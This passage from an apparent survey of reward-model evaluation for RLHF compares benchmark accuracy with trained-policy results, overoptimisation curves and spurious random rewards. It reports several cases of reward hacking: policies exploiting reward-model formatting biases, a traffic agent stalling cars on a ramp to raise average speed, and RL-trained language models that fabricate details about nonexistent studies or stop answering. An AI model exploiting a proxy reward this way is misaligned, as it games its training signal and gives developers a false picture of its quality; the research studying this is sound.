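where J is the average gold score, π₀ the starting policy, π the policy trained on the proxy and π\* the policy trained on the gold model itself with the same settings. A value of 1 means that the proxy trained as good a policy as the gold model did. This is a fairer comparison than most for judging a reward, because a weakness of the optimiser will usually hold back both policies and partly cancel.

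They compared this ratio with the proxy's accuracy on the *RewardBench* items, taking the gold model's preferences as correct.

| Optimiser | Spearman correlation | Pearson correlation | Mean reciprocal rank of the most accurate proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 0.753 | 0.752 | 0.633 |
| PPO | 0.610 | 0.640 | 0.517 |

The last column is the most useful to someone who has to pick one reward model. It shows how the policy trained on the most accurate proxy ranks among the nine, as an average of one divided by its rank. Always picking the best would score 1, always picking the second best 0.5, and picking at random about 0.31. Picking by accuracy is clearly better than picking at random, but with PPO the most accurate reward model is often not the best one.

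This was also a favourable test for accuracy, because the ten reward models differed mainly in how many labels were wrong, whereas reward models from different companies also differ in their base model and data.

Wen and colleagues also worked out what accuracy would predict if errors were pure noise. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus an independent random error, and both are normally distributed. When selection raises the proxy score by one point, only a fraction of that point is a real gain, and the rest comes from picking outputs with lucky errors. They calculated the relation between this fraction and accuracy numerically, but it has a simple form:

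real fraction = sin²(180° × (accuracy − 0.5))

A reward model that is right on 75% of pairs would pass on 0.50 of each gain. The fraction would be 0.90 at 90% accuracy and 0.21 at 65%. Good reward models reach about 65% on the human votes in Preference Proxy Evaluations.

In the experiments, accuracy alone was not enough to predict the result of training, although this model implies that it should be. With one of the ten as the gold model, stronger selection did almost no harm, while with another the gold score eventually declined for nearly every proxy, even at similar accuracies. Random label flips are about as close to pure noise as an experiment can get, yet the reward models fitted to those labels still made errors that optimisation could exploit.

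One easy improvement was to test the reward model on more responses per prompt. Moving from two responses to five raised the correlation with the PPO results from 0.64 to as much as 0.69, a small gain given error bars of about 0.03 to 0.05. Testing on responses from the same model that will be trained didn't help consistently.

### High scores that PPO did not reward

*RewardBench 2* compared the two optimisers on a larger scale. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts, most of them new. On most prompts, the reward model has to pick the one good response out of four, so random guessing would score 25%.

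For the best-of-N test, Tulu 3 8B SFT wrote 16 responses to each question from seven standard evaluations, and each of the 113 reward models selected the response it scored highest. The average result correlated at 0.87 with the benchmark score. That is high, but the two tests are nearly the same task, since both require the reward model to find the good response, among four in the benchmark and among 16 in the best-of-N test.

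The PPO test started from the same Tulu model, which averaged 54.1 on nine evaluations. The 17 reward models fall into four groups. The best-of-N and PPO columns average different sets of evaluations, so scores are comparable only within a column.

| Reward models | Number | Benchmark score | Best-of-N result | PPO result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu base, matching training prompts | 9 | 49.8 to 68.7 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
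| The same, with deliberately flipped labels | 3 | 6.1 to 42.0 | 20.8 to 49.8 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| Tulu base, other training prompts | 2 | 65.6 to 66.7 | 49.2 to 50.0 | 57.0 to 58.5 |
| Llama Instruct base | 3 | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.7 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 56.4 |

The Llama-based reward models had the highest benchmark scores and the best results in best-of-N, but PPO with them barely improved the policy. One of them scored 72.9 on the benchmark and raised the policy's score from 54.1 to 54.5. A Tulu-based reward model that scored 49.8 on the benchmark raised the policy's score to 60.2.

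The correlation between benchmark score and PPO result is 0.72 over all 17 reward models, but −0.72 when the three with flipped labels are excluded. For best-of-N, the correlation over the same 14 reward models is 0.66. A benchmark like this can therefore screen out terrible reward models, but a developer who chose the top scorer among the remaining 14 would have picked the one that trained the worst policy.

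In the first group, the reward models' benchmark scores made no visible difference to the policies they trained. Nine reward models whose scores spanned 19 points produced policies within 1.2 points of one another. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) similarly remarks that a good policy often doesn't need a perfectly accurate reward model. It may also be that these nine evaluations don't measure what the policies learned from the better reward models.

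The developers attribute the poor PPO results to the reward model and the policy having different base models or different training prompts. The gap remained when they repeated the runs with a weaker KL penalty, so a badly chosen penalty is a less likely cause. They recommend using the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to train a new one from one's own base model, instead of downloading the finished model.

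Using the same base model for the reward model and the policy is a sensible precaution, though the evidence for it comes from three Llama-based reward models and one policy. How different two models have to be before the mismatch matters is also unclear. The mismatch here was mild, because Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct are both versions of the same pretrained model. In the DPO experiment by Frick and colleagues, a reward model from the unrelated InternLM2 family trained the third-best Llama policy. The two experiments used different optimisers, so their results don't contradict each other, but a mismatch in base models evidently doesn't always ruin training.

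### Why best-of-N is easier to predict

Wen and colleagues describe best-of-N as "a more localized and stable optimization algorithm". To illustrate, suppose a policy has five equally likely outputs, with intended rewards of 8, 6, 4, 2 and 0. One reward model ranks the worst output first and the other four in the right order. A second ranks the best output first, followed by the outputs worth 2, 0, 6 and 4. Each orders six of the ten pairs correctly, an accuracy of 60%.

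The table shows the average intended reward when the reward model picks from a random selection of different outputs.

| Outputs to pick from | Worst output ranked first | Best output ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 6.8 |
| All 5 | 0 | 8 |

With two outputs to pick from, every pair counts equally, as in ranking accuracy, and the two reward models do about equally well. As selection gets stronger, the result depends increasingly on which output each model ranks first, and accuracy hardly reflects this. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) criticizes ranking accuracy for treating every disagreement with the intended reward as harmful, although different errors affect training in different ways and some even help it.

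Best-of-N can't move the policy very far from where it started. It can select an output only if the policy produces it among the N samples, so it makes no output more than N times as likely. With N = 16, an error that affects one output in a million will affect at most 16 in a million afterwards. If the test data come from the starting policy, the same limit keeps the coverage constant K in the regret bounds for EPIC at or below N, and a low average error on those data then guarantees a low regret. PPO has no such limit. Over thousands of updates it can turn a one-in-a-million output into the usual one, and Wen and colleagues ran it without a KL penalty.

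In their experiments, the test items that best predicted best-of-N results paired a middling response with a poor one, while those that best predicted PPO results paired an excellent response with a middling one. PPO moves the policy towards responses that the gold model rates highly, so the proxy needs to be able to rank good responses against one another.

Best-of-N also treats each prompt separately, while PPO changes one set of weights used for all prompts. In the same study, a proxy's accuracy on mathematics items correlated at 0.61 with its best-of-N results in mathematics, but at only 0.15 with its PPO results there. Accuracy on safety items correlated more strongly with the PPO results in mathematics, at 0.31. Training on one kind of prompt evidently affects how the policy responds to other kinds.

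Finally, best-of-N involves no training that could go wrong. In the *RewardBench 2* test, all 113 reward models chose from the same stored responses, so any difference in the results came from the reward models. PPO results also depend on the learning rate, the seed and the stopping point. Razin and colleagues showed that even an accurate reward model can score the policy's outputs too close together for the policy to learn from them.

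The DPO runs by Frick and colleagues change the policy's weights, but the policy learns only from responses that the starting model wrote, and the reward model never scores anything the policy generates later. This may be part of why accuracy predicted their results fairly well. They warn that methods like PPO may be more prone to over-optimisation and could need different qualities in a reward model.

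### Two judges with the same scores

Some newer reward models are language models that write out an assessment of two responses before naming the better one. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares two models used this way. Qwen3-14B is a general-purpose model from Alibaba, and RRM-32B is a larger one trained specifically to reason about which response is better. They score almost identically on three benchmarks.

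| Benchmark | Score of Qwen3-14B | Score of RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.1 | 74.7 |
| RewardBench 2 | 87.9 | 88.5 |
| Preference Proxy Evaluations (human votes) | 65.2 | 65.1 |

Each judge was then used to train a Qwen3-8B policy with PPO, under the same settings. For every prompt, the judge compared the policy's response with a reference response from another model, and the policy received +1 if its response won and −1 if it didn't. Both policies' rewards rose throughout training. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B also kept improving on outside tests of science, coding, instruction following and general conversation, while the average score of the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

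Lai and colleagues looked for the cause in the judges' written reasons. In one of their examples, a user is upset about a presentation that went terribly. One response is kind and uses bullet points, while the other is a clinical paragraph about the amygdala. A judge may choose the kind response because bullet points are easy to read, and the benchmark counts this as correct, since the kind response is also the one with bullet points. But a policy trained with this judge can learn to write bullet points without being kind, and the judge will reward it.

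To measure this, they had Google's Gemini 3 Pro write or compile a reference explanation for each benchmark item, then check whether the judge's reasons matched it. On HelpSteer3, RRM-32B gave the wrong reasons for 59% of its correct choices and Qwen3-14B for 40%. The gap was similar on the other two benchmarks. Their fidelity score is the share of all items for which a judge gets both the choice and the reasons right.

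They then correlated both measures with the average results of the trained policies. On the three benchmarks, the correlations were 0.37, 0.38 and 0.22 for ordinary accuracy, and 0.95, 0.92 and 0.96 for the fidelity score.

Most of this contrast comes from the single collapse. Among the six policies that did not collapse and for which the paper publishes average results, ordinary accuracy has correlations of 0.81, 0.66 and 0.65 with those results, and the fidelity score has correlations of 0.90, 0.81 and 0.92. Fidelity still correlates more strongly, but by a much smaller margin. RRM-32B should not be dismissed as an outlier, because a collapse is what a developer most wants to foresee. But this is only one collapse in one run, and it may have other causes. For example, Qwen3-14B belongs to the same model family as the policy, which the results in *RewardBench 2* suggest can help.

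Two of the six judges had also been trained to give reasons that matched the reference explanations, and the policies trained with them were the two best. That supports the training method Lai and colleagues propose, but it is weaker evidence that fidelity would predict results for judges trained in other ways. Among the other four judges, fidelity predicted policy results less well. When Lai and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B further on choices alone, its fidelity on HelpSteer3 fell from 44.5 to 40.1, yet the policy trained with it averaged slightly higher, at 59.4 instead of 59.1.

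### Larger reward models and the pull of style

Wang and colleagues found a similar bias towards surface features in ordinary reward models that only output a number. They trained models of four sizes on the same data and scored them on the original *RewardBench*.

| Parameters | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| 7 billion | 91.98 |
| 14 billion | 93.22 |
| 32 billion | 93.56 |
| 72 billion | 95.15 |

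The benchmark differences are small, but the smaller models' scores depended more on the style of a response than on its quality. Wang and colleagues tested the policies on Arena-Hard, where a language model judges the answers, with and without a correction for style. The effect carried over, as the correction lowered scores more for policies trained on smaller reward models. Without it, a developer would have missed that part of the improvement from the smaller reward models was due to formatting.

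They also found that the 72-billion-parameter reward model better handled the unfamiliar responses a policy starts to produce during training, but they still had to take several precautions. Prompts from outside the reward model's training data often made the run unstable or caused it to collapse, so they used only prompts from that data. Including mathematics prompts lowered the score on a mathematics competition test by 2%, so they removed those too. They also added a penalty for responses that drifted from English into another language, because the reward model didn't reliably give these low scores. The good final policy is therefore evidence for the reward model combined with these precautions. If a different reward model were tested with the same recipe, the precautions would still be designed for the first model's weaknesses.

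Their experience with benchmark scores matches the PPO results above. Reward models with low scores typically trained poor policies, but the highest scorer didn't always train the best one. They attribute this to both the benchmark and the variation that RLHF adds.

The results also depended heavily on which test they used. These are the scores of their 8-billion-parameter reasoning model before and after the same RLHF stage.

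| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard (answers judged by a language model) | 71.7 | 89.9 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 56.7 | 67.3 |
| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 66.3 | 45.5 |

This reward model is excellent by the first test but harmful by the last. Wang and colleagues explain that the qualities people like in a response can conflict with strict rules such as a word limit. A later training stage repaired the damage. But a study of benchmark scores that used IFEval as its measure of success would have ranked this reward model near the bottom.

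### Noise in the trained policies

All of these studies treat the trained policy as the standard and ask whether the benchmark agrees with it. But the policy's result is itself a measurement, taken with one optimiser and usually one run, and noise in it lowers the correlation even if the benchmark is perfect. The standard formula is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the benchmark × reliability of the result)

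where reliability is the share of the variation in a measurement that would show up again if someone repeated it. If the benchmark has a reliability of 0.9 and the training result 0.5, then even a perfect relationship would appear as a correlation of 0.67.

Uncertainty from the voting accounts for roughly 8% of the variation in the Arena Scores, since the margins of error are about 10 points either way and the nine scores have a standard deviation of about 17. That would hardly lower the correlation. But the margins only cover how the scores might vary with different votes on the same nine policies, not how much a policy's score would change if Frick and colleagues trained it again with another seed.

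This missing figure matters most where the policies' scores are close together. In *RewardBench 2*, the policies trained with the nine matched reward models have average scores with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. If repeating a run typically changed the average by that much, all the differences among the nine could be luck, and no benchmark could predict them. *RewardBench 2* also reports the best checkpoint found over a variety of settings. This gives each reward model a fair chance, but it hides any that would have ruined the policy with longer training or less carefully chosen settings. Lai and colleagues kept the settings fixed, so a judge could fail in their study because the settings didn't suit it.

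When a model grades the policies, its biases also affect the results, as they did with the robot videos. If it gives higher scores to the same formatting as the reward model does, a policy that has learned to exploit the reward model will look successful, and the benchmark that gave that reward model a low score will look wrong. Arena-Hard's style correction and human votes can both help, although formatting can sway people too.

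Repeated runs would at least measure how much the results vary by chance. Three seeds for each of the 17 reward models in *RewardBench 2* would take about 39,000 GPU hours, or 70% of what the entire project used.

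## One reward model under weak and strong optimisation

Repeating a training run with new seeds shows how much of the result is due to chance, but not how the result would change with twice as much training. A fault in a reward model affects a policy only once the policy produces outputs that the reward model misjudges. The policy may produce none of these after a little training and little else after a lot. The verdict on a fixed reward model, and its ranking against another, can therefore change with the strength of the optimiser.

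### The curves of 2022

The founding experiment, now four years old, used models from the GPT-3 family. Gao and colleagues trained their proxy reward models on up to 90,000 pairs labelled by the gold model, and tracked the gold score as they optimised against each proxy with best-of-N or PPO. They shifted the scores so that the starting policy scored 0, and scaled the gold scores to a standard deviation of 1.

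Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting policy. Two formulas fitted the average gold score R:

best-of-N: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

A larger α means a faster gain, and a larger β means an earlier decline. With best-of-N, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value of zero at d = α/β. With reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1). Gao and colleagues found the formulas by trying different forms, and they note that the one for reinforcement learning can't be right very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite. They chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it then predicted the gold scores up to N = 60,000.

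Purely random, normally distributed errors in the proxy can't explain the decline, because part of every gain in proxy score would still be a real improvement. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to reward models failing on outputs unlike their training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, a reward model may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

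One test question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With N = 10, a small proxy picked "A sponge". With N = 100 it picked an answer about a tornado, and the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34. With N = 30,000 it picked an answer about a pothole, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than the sponge. Gold scores on single questions are this erratic, and the smooth curves appear only in averages over many questions. The pothole answer's high score also shows that a gold model isn't always a good judge.

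### Two reward models that swap places

An invented example shows how the ranking of two reward models can change. Under best-of-N, reward model A has α = 1 and β = 0.25, and reward model B has α = 0.7 and β = 0.1.

| N | KL divergence | Gold score with A | Gold score with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.95 | 1.11 |
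| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.66 | 1.21 |

A is ahead of B until N reaches about 147, where A also peaks. B keeps improving until N is about 570,000. An experimenter who tests with N = 16 will therefore prefer A, and one who tests with N = 1,000 will prefer B, though neither has made a mistake.

A difference in size alone should rarely cause such a swap. In the reinforcement learning runs by Gao and colleagues, α was about the same for reward models of all sizes, and larger ones had a smaller β. When α is equal, the reward model with the smaller β produces a higher gold score at every d above 1. But the difference can be small under weak optimisation. With α = 1 and β values of 0.3 and 0.4, the gold scores at d = 1.5 are 1.32 and 1.26, a gap that is easy to miss in a noisy experiment. At d = 10 they are 3.09 and 0.79.

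### More capable agents on the same flawed reward

Using a larger neural network is another way to optimise harder, besides training for longer. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents on nine deliberately flawed rewards in four simulations. They mainly varied the size of the agent's network, by a factor of 100 to 10,000 depending on the simulation.

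In one traffic task, the intended reward favours short journeys, but the proxy rewards high average speed. Small networks learned to merge a car from the ramp onto the highway, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp. Average speed rose because far more cars were on the highway than on the ramp, but the passengers on the ramp stayed stuck.

This change was abrupt. At a certain network size, the proxy reward jumped and the intended reward dropped. Pan and colleagues call this a phase transition and found it with four of the nine rewards.

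| Simulation | Flaw in the proxy reward | Intended reward fell with larger networks | Abrupt change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Uses speed instead of journey time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Pandemic | Penalises harm to health too little | No | No |
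| Pandemic | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid (Atari) | Gives smooth movement too little weight | No | No |
| Riverraid (Atari) | Adds a penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Blood glucose | Uses health risk instead of cost | Yes | No |

A reward marked "no" in the table may still be unsafe. Pan and colleagues trained a Riverraid agent on a reward that undervalued smooth movement. Using larger networks did not reveal the fault, but when they trained the agent for longer, the intended reward rose at first and then fell.

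Some of the other results depend on what counts as the intended reward. In the pandemic task, the larger network imposed restrictions earlier and kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. The intended reward fell because Pan and colleagues had included in it the political cost of restricting people before they could see a reason. In the glucose task, the larger network lowered the patient's health risk but used more insulin than a poorer patient might want to pay for. Both proxies leave out something that matters to someone, but these agents' behaviour looks much less like cheating than blocking the ramp does.

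The traffic result is the clearest case of a weak optimiser hiding a bad reward. Someone who had tried only small networks would have seen cars merging sensibly and approved the speed reward. The reward's share of the regret was already large, but the network's limits made the training's share negative. Similarly, the insulin reward that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues repaired passed a test with new seeds, then failed under longer training.

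Checking whether the proxy and the intended reward were correlated would not have given reliable warning, because in most of the cases where the intended reward fell, the two were still positively correlated across the agent's own runs. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy, usually a small or medium-sized network. They tested three detectors on five tasks. Each detector had at least one task where its chance of rating a bad policy as more suspicious than a good one was below 60%, compared with 50% for guessing.

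Larger language models do not necessarily exploit a reward model sooner. Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found that the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, with nearly the same gap between proxy and gold scores. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend. The policies also only wrote answers to prompts, so they had no equivalent of parking a car on the ramp. Gao and colleagues warn that more capable models might break the pattern.

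### Putting a number on overoptimisation

A curve contains more information than a single score, but it is harder to compare across many reward models. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, reduced it to one number, the degree of overoptimisation:

γ = ∫₀ᵏ |f(x) − g(x)| dx / ∫₀ᵏ f(x) dx

Here x is the same distance as d above, f is the fitted best-of-N curve for a trusted reward, g is the curve for the reward model under test, and k is the largest distance tested. If the curves coincide, γ is 0.

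For mathematics problems, the correctness of the answer served as a trusted reward that needed no human judges. A policy wrote 1,024 solutions to each of 500 problems, and 14 publicly available reward models scored them. This required more than 500,000 scores from each reward model, which is a lot of computation for a benchmark, but it required no policy training.

The degree of overoptimisation predicted how well the reward models did in practice, accounting for more than 70% of the variation in results after PPO (r² > 0.7). It also predicted best-of-64 results well, but some of this correlation is expected on the same 500 problems, because γ summarises a curve that includes the 64-sample result. The PPO results and those on a separate set of Chinese entrance exam problems are better evidence.

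Kim and colleagues also compared 16 benchmark designs, looking for one that would predict γ with little compute. These are the results for six of them, using one of their two policies, and correctness as the trusted reward.

| Correct solutions | Incorrect solutions | r² with γ |
|---|---|---|
| One, written by a person | One, from a version of GPT-4 without RLHF | 0.03 |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | One, from a version of GPT-4 without RLHF | 0.18 |
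| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | One, from a randomly chosen model | 0.82 |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | Three restyled versions of one GPT-4o solution | 0.21 |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | Three, from randomly chosen models | 0.92 |
| Three, from randomly chosen models | Three, from randomly chosen models | 0.94 |

The top row shows the original *RewardBench* design for mathematics questions, which predicts almost nothing. The human solutions average 219 tokens and the GPT-4o rewrites 407, while the incorrect GPT-4 solutions tend to be wordy. A reward model can therefore get many items right by using length or style. The better designs remove this shortcut and include mistakes from several models, which cover more of the errors a policy might make.

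Kim and colleagues warn against choosing a benchmark only because it predicts γ. One benchmark design had an r² of nearly 0.9 with γ but only 0.74 with PPO results, while another reached more than 0.83 with PPO results. They recommend using γ as a tool and not as the goal. One reason for caution is that γ comes from best-of-N, which selects only from outputs the starting policy already produces.

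The value of γ also depends on k. For example, with f(x) = x and g(x) = x − 0.25x², γ equals k/6, so it is 0.17 if the test stops at a distance of 1 and 0.5 if it stops at 3. A single value of γ therefore still describes a reward model under a particular amount of optimisation.

### The curves with current models

The general shape, a rise followed by a fall, has held up better than the exact formulas. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested methods such as DPO, which train on preferences without a separate reward model, and used win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of gold scores. The 2022 formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-N curve, fitted about as well as the 2022 formula, so the data don't settle which of the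 two is right.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, offer an explanation for the rise. Suppose that the intended rewards of possible responses are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. They prove that a policy at KL divergence K from its starting point can gain at most

σ√(2K)

which is proportional to d, like the rising part of the 2022 curves. A second limit comes from the data. With M comparisons, of which only a fraction p of the responses are relevant to any given prompt, the gain is at most

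σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM))

Moving further from the starting policy stops helping once the KL divergence K reaches roughly log(pM), so doubling the number of comparisons raises the useful divergence by only about 0.7. A developer who trains much harder against a reward model without collecting far more data should expect little improvement.

In experiments by Aouad and colleagues, a gold model with 70 billion parameters labelled between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy with error-free labels, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, and one based on log M explained 99.0%. The experiment therefore supports slow growth but doesn't single out the √(log M) formula. The theory predicts a plateau rather than a decline because its ideal proxy is the best possible estimate from the data. The researchers tested best-of-N and a reweighting of stored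 responses, but didn't train any policies.

In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained policies using small Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 models and the reinforcement learning algorithm RLOO. With a KL penalty, the gold score levelled off instead of collapsing, and later fell by at most 0.10 standard deviations. It fell further with a looser penalty than with stricter ones, though this comparison relies on an exploratory run.

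A flat gold score can hide a growing problem. Wang and colleagues measured the share of the gain in proxy reward that the gold reward did not match:

1 − (gain in gold reward) / (gain in proxy reward)

In one run this share was 7% at step 50 and 39% at step 600. Someone who had stopped at step 50 would have concluded that nearly all of the proxy's gains were real. When the policy and the reward model both came from the Qwen family, formatting accounted for 35% of the unmatched reward by the end of reinforcement learning, but best-of-N with up to 256 samples showed no such effect.

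The policies also learned behaviour that the ordinary test prompts barely covered. When asked about studies, laws and towns that do not exist, the policies trained against the Qwen reward model invented details in 97% to 100% of cases, compared with 83% to 95% before training. Policies trained against the Llama reward model learned to avoid answering, and the Llama policy among them answered only 2% of neutral factual questions correctly, down from 35% before training. The gold score on general prompts had only levelled off, so it barely reflected how badly this policy now handled simple questions.

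*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) reports a case where two reward models swap rank during training. The reward models are language models that compare two stories, and the policy trains on those comparisons with online DPO, which keeps generating new pairs as the policy changes. Both judges have 4 billion parameters and reason before answering, but one is off the shelf and the other has extra training as a judge. The policy trained with the second judge peaked at an Elo rating of 803, as measured by a larger gold model. By step 460 it had fallen to 501, while the off-the-shelf judge's policy was at 542. The judge with extra training is therefore the better choice if the developer keeps the best checkpoint, but not if they keep the one from step 460.

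With judges of this reasoning type, larger policies also peaked earlier. A policy with 4 billion parameters peaked at around step 320 and one with 8 billion at around step 130, though the larger policy peaked higher. This does not necessarily contradict the 2022 result on policy size, because Gao and colleagues compared peaks by KL divergence and Raychev and colleagues by training step. A larger policy could reach the same KL divergence in fewer steps. Raychev and colleagues could not check this or fit a formula because the stored KL values were too heavily processed.

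Stronger optimisation did not always lower the gold rating. With a judge that answers without reasoning, loosening the constraint that holds the policy near its starting point raised the peak gold rating from 357 to 1,122. These policies were apparently still at the stage where more optimisation raises the rating. All of the ratings come from one gold model, and its standard can be odd. In one setting, it rated a policy highly even though 94% of the policy's stories opened with the same line.

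### Stating how hard the optimiser pushed

A rollout evaluation is most informative when it plots the intended score throughout training, with the KL divergence at each point. A few saved checkpoints are enough to show whether the score was still rising when training stopped, and evaluating them takes far less compute than another training run. Adding the proxy score to the plot shows how much of the apparent gain is real.

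A study that can measure only one point should report the KL divergence and training budget at that point, along with the optimiser, the KL penalty and the size of the policy. It should also say whether the result comes from the last checkpoint or the best one, since that choice decides which of the two judges in the story-writing experiment wins. Readers need to know the optimiser because KL divergence isn't comparable between methods. Gao and colleagues found that best-of-N and reinforcement learning looked much more alike when they plotted the gold score against the proxy score, so that plot is better for comparing the two.

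Extending a curve beyond the tested range is risky. The best-of-N formula predicted results well beyond the data used to choose it, but the agents in the traffic simulation changed their behaviour suddenly at a certain network size. A developer who plans to train a larger policy, or to train for longer, needs a new test at that size and training length. In the invented example, A beats B with best-of-16 but not once N passes 147, so the result at 16 does not show that A is the better reward model at every N.

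## Random rewards that raise mathematics scores

The rewards in the experiments so far all carried some information about the task. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) rewarded a language model at random, regardless of its answers. Its score on a standard mathematics test rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when it was trained with correct rewards. Anyone who judged the random reward by the policy it trained would have called it a good reward for mathematics.

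### Five rewards for the same model

Shao and colleagues used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which replaces the reward model with an automatic check. The language model writes a solution to a problem, and a program gives the solution a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the known answer and 0 if it doesn't. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model that Alibaba had specialised for mathematics, and tested it on the 500 problems of MATH-500. It solved 49.4% of them before training.

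They then changed the rule for awarding the 1 and kept everything else the same.

| Reward | A response earns 1 if | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | its final answer is right | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | it gives the most common of 64 answers from the untrained model | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | it gives the majority answer, on problems where the majority is wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | a coin comes up heads | 21.4 |
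| Format | it puts something in a box, the usual way to mark a final answer | 13.8 |

Mathematics scores also rose by 15 to 20 points when each response had a 70%, 30% or even 0.1% chance of earning the reward, instead of 50%, though some runs took longer than others. When the chance was zero, the model didn't change.

The random, incorrect and format rewards nearly always failed to improve models outside the Qwen family. Llama models and the Allen Institute's OLMo models mostly showed no change or got worse. Shao and colleagues also retested two published methods that need few or no labelled answers. Both worked well on Qwen models but often did not improve the others.

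### Why a coin flip should teach nothing

The training algorithm was GRPO, a relative of PPO. For each problem the model writes 16 responses, and GRPO compares each reward with the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If most of a model's responses are correct, random rewards will give correct responses most of the positive advantages, but also most of the negative ones. The high share of correct responses therefore doesn't by itself explain why random rewards raise scores.

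Write A for the advantage of a response and g for the change to the network's weights that would make this response more likely. The coin doesn't depend on the response, so

average of (A × g) = (average of A) × (average of g) = 0 × (average of g) = 0

Averaged over the coin flips, every response earns the same reward, so the reward favours no response over another, just as if it were zero everywhere. Individual updates still change the model, but the reward gives those changes no consistent direction. The gain in scores must therefore come from the training procedure, the starting model or the test.

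### How clipping can break the symmetry

The calculation leaves out clipping. GRPO makes several updates on each batch of responses, and clipping limits how far the policy can move before it generates new ones. Let ρ be the current probability of a token (a word or part of a word) divided by its probability when the model wrote the response. In these experiments, a token with a positive advantage gets no further push upwards once ρ exceeds 1.2, and a token with a negative advantage gets no further push downwards once ρ falls below 0.8.

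While a token's new probability is between 0.8 and 1.2 times its old one, the upward and downward pushes still cancel on average. Above 1.2 only the downward pushes remain, and below 0.8 only the upward ones, so clipping tends to pull the token back towards its old probability. Shao and colleagues use two examples to show that clipping affects likely and unlikely tokens differently.

| Old probability | Pulled up if it falls below | Pulled down if it rises above |
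|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.68 | 1.02 |
| 0.02 | 0.016 | 0.024 |

The likely token's probability can never reach the upper clipping limit of 1.02, so clipping can only push it up. Clipping starts to hold back the unlikely token after its probability rises by less than half a percentage point. Over many updates, the model should become more likely to do what it already usually does, even though the rewards contain no information.

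Some of the evidence fits the clipping explanation. With clipping, the average probability of the tokens in the model's own responses rose during training, and without clipping it stayed about constant. Shao and colleagues also prevented clipping in three ways, and none of them gave a reliable improvement over 650 steps. But two of the three also cut the number of updates by a factor of eight, which could explain the lack of improvement. The third removed clipping from the code, and its results varied wildly between random seeds, with some runs improving a lot. Shao and colleagues left the exact mechanism to future work in the first version of the paper, but they present clipping as the explanation in the revised version of February 2026.

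### Amplified habits and low starting scores

Making a model more predictable raises its score only if its usual behaviour is better than the alternatives. Shao and colleagues found one such habit in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which wrote Python code in 65% of its answers and predicted the output without being able to run the code. It was right in 60.9% of these answers and in 28.0% of the rest. Training on random rewards raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6%.

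The other models had no such habit to amplify. The Llama models wrote no code. One version of OLMo wrote code in 98% of its answers, but only 21% of those were right, compared with 40% of its answers in plain language.

To check that the habit of writing code matters, Shao and colleagues made the models begin every answer with a statement that they would use Python. This raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 15.0 points without any training and lowered that of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct by 21.6. The habit affects the score, but it doesn't account for the whole gain from training. If answers with and without code had stayed as accurate as before, raising the share with code from 65% to 95.6% would have added about 10 points, less than half of the 21.4 points gained. The incorrect reward also raised the MATH-500 score just as much when only responses without Python could earn it. Shao and colleagues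 suggest that training also amplifies other useful habits, such as avoiding repetition.

Part of the gain may only make up for a poor prompt. In a follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, the same team reported that a meaningless prompt raised the model's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over Qwen's default prompt, nearly as much as random rewards did, without any training. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, found that the official chat template, the standard text that wraps each question, substantially lowered the scores of Qwen's base models. Much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent gain from training only returned it to the level it had already reached without the template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make a similar objection to several results of this kind. If training is supposed to improve a model's reasoning, the trained model should at least beat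 the original model given a better prompt.

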